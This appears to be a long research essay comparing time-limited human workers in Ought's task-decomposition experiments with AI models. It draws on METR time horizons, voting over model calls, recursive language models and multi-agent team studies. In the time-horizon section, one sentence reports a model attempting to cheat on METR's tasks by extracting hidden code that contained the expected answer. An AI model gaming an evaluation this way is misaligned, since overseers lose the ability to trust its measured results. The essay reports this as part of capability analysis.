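Ngo's reasons for expecting AI to handle short tasks first also apply to decomposition. Staying coherent over a long period is hard, even for people. The longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training. Long tasks also take more computing power and more real time to train on, so developers can collect fewer examples. Ought had a similar reason for recording short pieces of human work. Ngo also thought that projects lasting more than a year can almost always be split into subtasks that don't require an understanding of the whole project.

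Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, support the same conclusion. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared people and models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. The longer a task took people, the less often models completed it. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success across tasks.

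So the time a task takes humans does measure something that makes it hard for models. It doesn't follow that a model resembles a person with little time. Ngo's comparison limits the human's time but not the AI system's. Ngo also expected the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. On that view, a system that only just matches experts given 1,000 minutes would be far better than any human at ten-minute tasks.

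### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first has skilled people attempt each task. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a few very slow people don't distort much. A model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The length h is the model's 50% *time horizon*.

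*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 50% success on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. A curve through those two points gives about 86% success on ten-minute tasks and about 20% on four-hour tasks.

A person with a one-hour limit matches the model on hour-long tasks. METR's human times are roughly log-normal, so their geometric mean is close to their median, and about half of the people who can do an hour-long task will finish it within the hour. But she should finish nearly every ten-minute task that she knows how to do, while the model fails one in seven. She will finish hardly any four-hour tasks in her hour, while the model finishes one in five.

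METR also estimated a time horizon for its human participants. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, but their horizon was only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The same method gave 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A 2025 model and people given a whole working day therefore had similar measured horizons, although they failed for different reasons.

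One of the paper's main authors warned against such misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. A time horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time the system can work alone. The system usually works much faster than a person. Horizons also depend on the kind of task, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at a screen than for software tasks.

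The scale is least clear at the lengths that Relay and Mosaic used. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model reads the instructions in seconds, but a person doing a ten-minute task may spend between two and a half and seven and a half minutes on the work itself.

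Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. Slower or faster participants would change every horizon on the chart. This matters more for comparing a ten-minute human with a weak model, which depends on the actual times, than for the trend across models.

### Knowledge without context

A time limit doesn't take away a person's knowledge, as the hurried grandmasters showed. A model lacks something other than time, and an experiment on METR's own code shows the difference.

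Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors spent on recent problems from one of their software repositories. The contractors were competent but had never seen the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes.

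The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The maintainers' easiest problem, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes. The contractor needed an hour and a half, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed all of about 30 attempts. The exact rates mean little now, because there were so few problems and the models date from 2024.

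But contractors and models had different weaknesses. The contractors often didn't know the tools, and had to ask what the program DVC was or remind themselves what bootstrapping means in statistics. The models could supply this knowledge but handled the wider context of a real codebase poorly. In METR's ordinary tasks too, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

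So the models in this experiment looked more like well-read newcomers than like hurried experts. A Relay player who opens a stranger's program is also a newcomer, which makes her a better stand-in than her ten-minute limit would suggest. A contractor given ten minutes is weak in the way the models were, and would still be reading in the time a maintainer could fix two of the five-minute problems.

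A commenter on Ngo's post argued that time limits miss this kind of knowledge. The physicist Edward Witten could answer in one second string theory questions that no AI system of the time could answer, because he had spent years building intuitions. The commenter himself had spent a month or two working out how to think about an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, and afterwards he could immediately list the consequences of a design change. He doubted that text in a context window could ever replace such learning, since no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

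Ngo replied that doing a month of original research on lidar is a one-month task, so the framework already counts it as hard. Asking an AI system the specific questions that one expert has been studying would not be a fair comparison. This is a reasonable defence of t-AGI as a way of rating machines, but an experimenter who gives an expert ten minutes still faces the problem the commenter described, because the expert can draw on her earlier months of research.

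### Ten minutes in tokens

Reading capacity is easier to compare, because minutes convert into text. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research puts silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At 240 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token:

| | Reading time | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic turn | 90 seconds | 360 | 480 |
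| Relay turn | 10 minutes | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Ought's planned turn | 15 minutes | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| GPT-3's context window (2020) | 6 minutes | 1,500 | 2,048 |
| A million-token context window | 52 hours | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

A ten-minute human matched the models of 2020 quite well. GPT-3's context window held about as much text as a person can read in six minutes, and a Relay player who kept a few minutes for thinking would have read about that much. This was a coincidence, since Shlegeris had proposed ten-minute turns three years earlier with no particular model in mind. Developers have since offered windows of a million tokens, which would take a person more than a working week just to read.

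Even in 2020, time limits and context limits worked differently. A model with 2,048 tokens in its window can use the exact wording of any of them. A person who has read 1,500 words in six minutes remembers the gist and has to look back for details. But she can skim ten pages and decide which one to read, while a model with a small window has to process them in pieces. Ought's caps on characters are closer to a small context window than a time limit is.

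### Copies that fail together

Models are less reliable on short tasks than their 50% horizons suggest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was more than ten times shorter, falling from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Part of the gap may come from how horizons are estimated. According to METR's January note, a curve with only two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

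Some of the failures look like haste. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed attempts by o1 and found that in 16 the model had given up too early, submitting either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. A Relay player with one minute left might do the same, but she would probably check her answer if she had another ten minutes. Nothing suggests that o1 stopped because it was short of time.

A bigger difference appears when several workers attempt the same node. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), citing work by Nguyen and Fithian, reports that in METR's data, one model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent attempts would do so in about 60% of cases.

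Zhao also cites a calculation that the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time is between 2.3 and 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If attempts at tasks of a given length were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need an 84% chance of success for all four to succeed half the time. On a curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a model reaches 84% only on tasks about seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. The measured gap is much smaller, so a model that succeeds or fails once at a task is likely to get the same result again.

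Different models also fail on many of the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks each model could complete and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

People disagree with each other more than copies of one model do. Ought's movie-review judges often differed over the same step, so one sceptic could stop a bad argument. Four copies of a model would be more likely to all miss the same flaw. Stuhlmüller had to pretend that his human workers were interchangeable, which is much closer to the truth for copies of one model. An all-human tree is therefore less consistent than a tree of model copies would be.

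### Who gains more from extra time?

Giving people and models the same time budgets, from short to long, tests the resemblance more directly. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) did this with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as writing faster code for a calculation on a graphics chip and repairing a model with scrambled internal representations of words. The problems have no single right answer, so a worker can keep improving her score.

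With two hours in total per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were spread over several separate attempts, so this result doesn't show what one person could do in 32 uninterrupted hours.

These agents have long been out of date, but the pattern in the results matters here. An agent that was much stronger than a person when both had two hours was weaker when both had 32. The number of human hours the agent was worth therefore depended on how long both worked.

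METR found a similar pattern in 2026 when it measured budgets in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training one per cent faster, though it called this estimate very uncertain. Most of the human time went into ideas that didn't work.

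Six models, with up to $10,000 for each run, tried to improve a speed record. This was a hard test, because volunteers had already spent almost two years finding the easy improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons, the budgets above which people were the better investment, ranged from $0 to $3,300.

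### Does the risk of failure fall as the work goes on?

Ord proposed a simple explanation for why models fail on long tasks. Suppose a model has the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of length h:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life. The 80% horizon should be about a third of h, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve.

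On this account, dividing a task into smaller pieces doesn't improve the chance of success unless somebody checks the pieces and redoes the bad ones. A model with a half-life of an hour has an 89% chance of completing ten minutes of work and a 50% chance of completing six such pieces in a row, which is the same as its chance of completing the undivided hour.

People seemed to do better than this on long tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. If so, a ten-minute turn takes away one of their main advantages over models. But he also pointed out that the participants differed in ability. A mixture of strong and weak people would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant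 risk.

According to Zhao, a 2026 study found that the risk appeared to fall during a task for models too, though less steeply than for people. Ord accepted that models probably don't have a constant risk after all.

Zhao then showed that curves of this kind can't establish whether the risk of failure falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is 50% on one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks it is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%, whereas a single half-life for all tasks would give 25%. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

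Repeated attempts provide a way to check whether the risk is constant within a task. In this example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, the same as one attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao proved that the two numbers match whenever the risk is constant within each task, provided that attempts are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If two attempts at a task both succeed more often than one attempt at a task twice as long, the risk tends to rise as the task goes on.

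For the five frontier models in METR's original data, they did. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao doesn't conclude that models get worse as they work, because human time may be a loose measure of difficulty for a model. Deciding between these explanations would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

The evidence that people learn during a task in a way that models don't is therefore weaker than Ord's first comparison suggested. RE-Bench is better evidence because its participants kept working on the same problems and gained more from the later hours.

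### Bob and the manual

Unlike a fresh model call, a person also remembers earlier nodes. The remaining difference is that Relay's volunteers had very little practice, whereas engineers train a model component on a great many examples of its job.

William Saunders, a co-author of Ought's movie-review experiment, thought people often have an incomplete picture of the workers in HCH, the ideal tree of humans consulting humans. They imagine Bob, a worker hired on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bob reads a question, thinks briefly, and either answers or asks subquestions. They hope the system will be safe because Bob means well and reasons as humans do. Saunders would find it hard to trust that a large system of Bobs would never hand control, on purpose or by accident, to an unsafe process.

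He described two alternatives. In one, a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions. For each, the team supplies the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the answers, so the "human" in the tree is a lookup in a table. In the other, Alice's team writes a manual on how to break up questions. Bob studies it carefully, and the team monitors his work. The team has already run many experiments with people like him.

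Bob with the manual is a compressed version of the table. Saunders compared him to a translator. Nobody could list every ten-word English sentence with its German translation, but a person can be trained to translate any of them.

Wei Dai objected that the table and the manual remove part of the original proposal's appeal. If Alice's team has to foresee every kind of question, safety again depends on researchers solving all the important problems in advance. Saunders partly agreed. He thought Bob could still catch things a table can't, such as a typo in a question, although very short messages leave him little to notice. Another commenter worried that errors would accumulate because each worker understands words slightly differently. Saunders answered that the manual could include definitions and examples.

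Saunders was arguing about safety more than ability, but his distinction affects what an experiment with ten-minute workers measures. Both Bobs have ten minutes, but only the trained Bob has learned when to split a question and how to word the pieces. A model component trained for the job would resemble him more than the first Bob. Relay and much of Mosaic tested something closer to the first Bob, so a model trained on their records would have learned to imitate beginners.

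### How weak is a weak model now?

The table lists 50% horizons on software tasks. The GPT-2 figure is from Kwa and colleagues, and the others are from METR's chart, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | In ten-minute turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 1/300 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 1/20 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.4 |
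| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 72 |

When Ought ran Relay, its ten-minute programmers were far stronger than any language model. They stood in for a model that didn't exist until some time between GPT-4 and o1. By 2026, a programmer with ten minutes was weaker than the models at this kind of work.

METR strongly warns about the uncertainty in its recent figures. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

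METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

Agents succeed less often on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's curve, with a horizon of 40 hours and a typical slope, would predict about 90% success on a three-hour task. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do.

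Context may explain part of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its code, the ratio METR found in its own repository suggests that a newcomer could need between 15 and 54 hours for work that takes them three. A 40-hour horizon would then predict about 70% success at 15 hours and about 44% at 54, so only the largest slowdown would bring the prediction down to OpenAI's figure. This is speculative, because METR found the ratio on much smaller problems, and newcomers probably catch up somewhat during longer ones. The type of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

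Models also remain weak at judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Assessing arguments is much of what Ought's judges did, so a person with a short turn may still do better than a model in that role.

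A modern model also becomes much weaker when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tested this on 43 benchmarks and found that models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of roughly three minutes. The horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019. A model restricted in this way is the closest current match for a worker with a very short turn.

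This measure is also relevant to Ought's worry about hidden state, the thinking that isn't written down. By this measure, a model can now do, without writing anything down, thinking that would take a human about three minutes. If the trend continues, that limit will pass ten minutes in less than two years.

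## Which results from human trees carry over to trees of models?

A group of people working in ten-minute pieces might solve a problem that model components would get wrong when given the same pages. Suppose a subquestion quotes the line "Do stay, I wasn't planning to sleep anyway," and asks whether the speaker wants her guest to leave. Most people recognize the sarcasm, although nothing on the page mentions it. A component that took the line literally would return the wrong answer, and the answers that depend on it could then be wrong too. People can also draw on memories of earlier work, which a fresh model call lacks. This may have helped Mosaic's participants when they returned to the same trees.

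Failures of human trees don't automatically carry over to trees of models either. Relay's volunteers were rushed and mostly inexperienced, and they spent little more than an hour on the average problem. Model components don't get tired or nervous, engineers can train them for the job, and an organiser can run thousands more of them overnight.

Whether a result carries over therefore depends on its cause. To find the cause, it helps to imagine giving the same page to an expert with unlimited time. If she still couldn't answer, the page lacks something, and every worker will have trouble with it. Otherwise, the original failure had something to do with the worker.

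### Structural and human causes

Evidence lost between fragments is the clearest structural case. Someone who sees only the quote about rich kids angry at their parents can't tell that the activists in the film are adults, however much time or intelligence they have. A tree of models given the same pages should make the same mistake, unless a model read the review during training, which would be a form of contamination.

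The amount of reading-in a worker has to do depends on the task and how it was split, but the time it takes depends on the worker. A model can read ten pages in seconds, but its owner pays for those pages every time a new call reads them. For models, reading-in should therefore use up money and computing power instead of minutes.

The bug that survived 41 Relay players also carries over only in part. An expert with an hour would probably have found the wrong line using what was on the page. But Relay accepted every handover without testing it, and any worker who sometimes makes mistakes will eventually pass one on. Chains of models should therefore get less reliable as they get longer, unless something checks the steps.

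Judges seem to disagree mostly when they are human, since copies of one model tend to fail on the same cases. A vote among model judges should therefore catch fewer errors than a vote among human judges.

The benefit of self-contained subtasks depends on the task rather than on who does it. For example, a model can work from a one-sentence request for a prime-number test as well as a person new to the project can. Decomposition should help models on tasks that split into such subtasks, and hurt them on tasks where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

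### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research group, ran an early test of decomposition with a real model. The group gave GPT-3 sums it couldn't do in one go, such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). In one condition, GPT-3 had to give the answer immediately. In the other, it got ten worked examples and wrote out intermediate steps. "Depth" is roughly the number of nested operations.

| Depth | Correct, answering directly | Correct, step by step | Steps containing a mistake |
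|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 80% |

Writing out the steps also gives a model more computation before it answers. EleutherAI tested whether this explained the gain by padding the direct questions with blank tokens until they were as long as the versions with written steps. GPT-3 did slightly worse with the padding, so the written steps themselves must have helped.

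Here a single call wrote and could see all the steps, so there were no separate workers. A second experiment used separate calls to compute a function h, defined in terms of two values of g, with g defined in terms of two values of f. One call listed the values it needed, other calls worked them out, and a further call combined them. Accuracy was 22.0% at depth 1, compared with 2.8% for direct answers, then fell to 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 2 and 3. Nothing checked the intermediate values, and one wrong value was enough to make the final answer wrong, as predicted for unchecked chains.

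The sample prompts that EleutherAI published contain mistakes. One defines g(x) as 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), then lists f(3) and f(7) as the values needed for g(5), when the correct ones are f(6) and f(2). If GPT-3 learned from prompts like this one, 22% probably understates what it could have done with correct examples. A person might have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

EleutherAI also tried multiple-choice word problems from a collection called MathQA. Guessing among the five options gives 20%, and GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% whether or not it worked in steps. These problems require a worker to recognise relations such as distance being speed times time, and the example solutions often left that part unstated. The result provides little evidence about whether word problems can be split, because GPT-3 was too weak to do the pieces. Experiments on models can thus be ambiguous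 in the same way as Relay, where some volunteers couldn't have solved the problems under any conditions.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checking every step prevents the decay. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. Leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and failed with more.

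Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks, and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which went into the next call's input. The notes in this relay never grow, because the positions of the 20 disks contain everything that matters about the moves so far.

Several calls attempted each move, and the software accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

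1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong. Accepting the first answer every time gives practically no chance of a million correct moves. Waiting until one answer leads by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and waiting for a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

The software also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The equivalent for Ought's human workers would be discarding a page because it was full of crossings-out.

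The small model GPT-4.1-mini completed all the moves without an error when each move required a lead of three votes. More advanced models would have cost more for little benefit, since their error rates on single moves were not much lower.

The voting depended on tiny steps. If each call had made 1,000 moves, only 37% of the replies would have been completely right, and with 10,000 moves, about one in 22,000. Two replies that long would almost never agree, so voting could not have selected an answer. Short turns are inefficient for people because each person must first read about the work so far. Here a page took almost no reading, so the shortest possible turn was also the most efficient.

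Voting worked better than the correlated failures in METR's data would suggest. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. At one error in a thousand, each run would have had about ten errors, so a strong tendency to repeat them should have shown up. The difference is probably because METR's tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and some are always too hard for a given model, whereas the moves in this puzzle are much alike. Still, a few moves were unexpectedly hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

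Voting makes errors more likely when most workers are wrong. If only 40% of judges recognize that a quote is misleading, a rule requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer 23% of the time. Ought's page about the high-school activists may have been such a case, in which a thousand more judges would have confirmed the mistake.

The experiment also left out the hardest part of what Ought was studying, because every call received the strategy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. They report promising early results with calls that decide for themselves how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, but it is still unknown which important problems divide into steps that a model usually gets right.

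### Pointers, code and sub-calls

In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, a model chooses how to split the text. The top call, the root, receives only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reaching the rest. Each further call receives only the piece that the root's code sends it. The root catches errors without voting on answers, by checking a shortened version of its code's output and retrying if something seems wrong.

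Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that could write code but could not make sub-calls, which shows how much the other workers contributed. These are the scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini doing the sub-calls:

| | Question and text given directly | Code only | Code and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
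| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

OOLONG requires a model to sort nearly every line of a long list by meaning and then answer a question about the totals. Code can't easily do the sorting because it has to rely on keywords, and sub-calls added 20 points. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on comparing nearly every pair of entries. The score there rose from almost zero to 58, even though a task with so many connections between its parts looks like a poor candidate for decomposition.

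This seems to contradict the prediction about evidence lost between fragments, but the two cases differ in an important way. In OOLONG-Pairs, everything that matters about an entry fits into a short label, and the question makes clear which labels to collect. Code can then compare the labels exactly. In the film review, no worker knew that anyone should be recording the activists' ages. Connections between the parts are manageable if someone knows beforehand what each worker should look for. The comparison also shows that code without any sub-calls achieved about three-quarters of the gain. (OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so none of these figures is very exact.)

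Letting sub-calls make further sub-calls helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where it scored 65.5 with two levels and 76.0 with three. It did not help Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, which scored 23.1 with one level, 19.0 with two and 21.1 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent coding errors, which additional levels passed on. The same problem occurred in Relay's longest chain.

They also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made up of connected subproblems. In a third condition, they added hints about how to divide the problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

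| | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The gains in chess and logic may come more from the code than from the division of labour, because a program can follow the rules of chess exactly. The maths and computer science scores are better evidence about decomposition. Without hints, the recursive system did much worse than the model alone, and with hints it did better. The model could evidently do much of the work in the pieces, so the system did badly without hints because of how the model had divided the problem. Relay's players likewise got the most done when a predecessor had left them a specific task.

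A model that is new to decomposition splits problems badly, just as an inexperienced person does. Adding one worked example of recursion to the instructions made GPT-5 better at OOLONG, even when the example came from an unrelated task. Training a small model on 1,000 recorded runs raised its scores by a median of 28% and made it more than three times faster. But engineers can train a model once and copy it, while each new volunteer has to learn from the beginning.

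*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter version, the closest of these systems to Ought's workspaces. The model keeps a stack of unfinished subproblems, called frames, and can see only the top one. When it solves a subproblem, only the answer goes back to the frame below, so a worker's reasoning is lost unless she includes it in her answer.

### When a team does worse than one agent

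If self-contained subtasks matter as much as the human results suggest, the same team of models should do well on some tasks and badly on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. An agent is a model that can use tools and take several steps.

The teams differed in what their members could see. In an independent team, agents saw only their own work, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned the pieces and read the results over several rounds. In a decentralised team, the agents read one another's answers and debated them. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates and the change relative to a single agent.

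| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and none of them needs the others' notes until the end. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide usefully. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third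 agent did anything necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and everyone could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of total steps, so each team member had fewer. This is a fair way to compare efficiency, but some teams may have failed because they used too many of their steps on messages, much as Mosaic's groups ran out of time. The study shows which tasks are worth splitting when total steps are fixed, and some of the losses might disappear with a higher limit. Kim and colleagues put the overhead of working in a team at 58% for independent agents and up to 515% for hybrid teams, so the extra work of reading in and handing over clearly carries over to models.

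*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that build web applications. As agents were added, token use per agent fell until there were about eight and then rose again, while the total kept growing. Eight agents can therefore each use fewer tokens than a single agent would, but together use several times as many.

The evidence for checking is weaker than it appears from Kim and colleagues' headline figures. They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams gave wrong answers only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures also didn't help predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). On command-line tasks, the centralised teams did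 worst. Meyerson and colleagues give better evidence for checking, because in their puzzle it is clear what would have happened without it.

Kim and colleagues also found that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The general tendency has reasonable support (p = 0.004), but the exact threshold does not, because its formula divides one estimated effect by another and the first could easily be zero or negative. The office tasks are an exception, since a single agent succeeded at 63% of them and the best team still improved on that. If the tendency holds, better models will gain less from splitting a task. Developers who want people to be able to inspect every step would then have to accept worse results or higher costs.

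### Could Ought's experiments have refuted decomposition?

*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a series of posts on whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them in this way. In the comments, Harth asked Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, about experiments with people. It seemed to Harth that amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it on something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, using participants who had little time and hadn't read the book.

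Shah agreed. He didn't expect a few people to solve such exercises without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought had expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about reaching larger trees by automating the choice of subquestions, or by storing and reusing earlier work. He thought Ought had tried things that would support a case for safety if they succeeded, rather than looking for an experiment whose failure would show that decomposition can't work.

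In December 2018, Ought called its experiments exploratory rather than a test of the idea, and it was already working on the tricks. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, built a question-answering system that reused people's recorded actions and tried it on expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After a person had worked through two small examples, the system could evaluate every other expression by itself. A few minutes of human work can therefore support a tree of any size, at least when the steps follow fixed rules. There are no such rules for judging a film review, so the stored steps would rarely fit the next question.

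The claim that some tree can answer a question is hard to refute, because a failure only rules out the trees someone has tried. The trees Shah had in mind were enormous. A tree in which every worker asks two subquestions has about 10³⁰ nodes after 99 levels, and perfect distillation could approximate it in 99 rounds. We can't learn much about trees of that size from seven sessions with ten people.

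Still, if no experiment could count against decomposition, experiments that seem to favor it would provide little support. Ought's results could have lowered confidence in decomposition without refuting it. If adding levels never improved the answers, even with capable workers and plenty of time, there would be less reason to expect ten more levels to help. Ought found no significant difference between depths 1 and 2, which is mild evidence against decomposition.

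Models have since made larger trees practical. Meyerson and colleagues used at least three calls for each of a million moves. At 90 seconds per call, people would have needed almost 79,000 hours, or about 39 years of full-time work. A laboratory could now try Harth's textbook exercise on a similar scale, using a book the models haven't seen and letting each call read only one page. If millions of these calls failed but the same model succeeded after reading the whole book, the size of the tree would no longer be a convincing explanation for the failure.

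### A proposed experiment

Experiments on decomposition so far have compared people with people, or models with models, on different tasks. The following proposal would compare people with models directly by giving both the same nodes.

An experimenter would build ten trees of ten nodes each, some about rule-based problems such as arithmetic and code, and others about reviews, contracts or arguments. The material should be too new for any of the models to have read. Every worker given a node would see the same page, with correct answers from the lower nodes already filled in, so a mistake in one node couldn't cause a failure in another.

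For each node, five people would have 2 minutes, another five would have 10 minutes and another five would have 60, which makes 1,500 attempts and 600 hours of work. At the $25 an hour that Ought paid its contractors in 2019, this would cost $15,000. To prevent contamination, nobody would attempt more than one node from the same tree, so the experiment would need at least 150 people. Five models, from a small one to the strongest available, would each attempt every node five times, with a fresh call each time.

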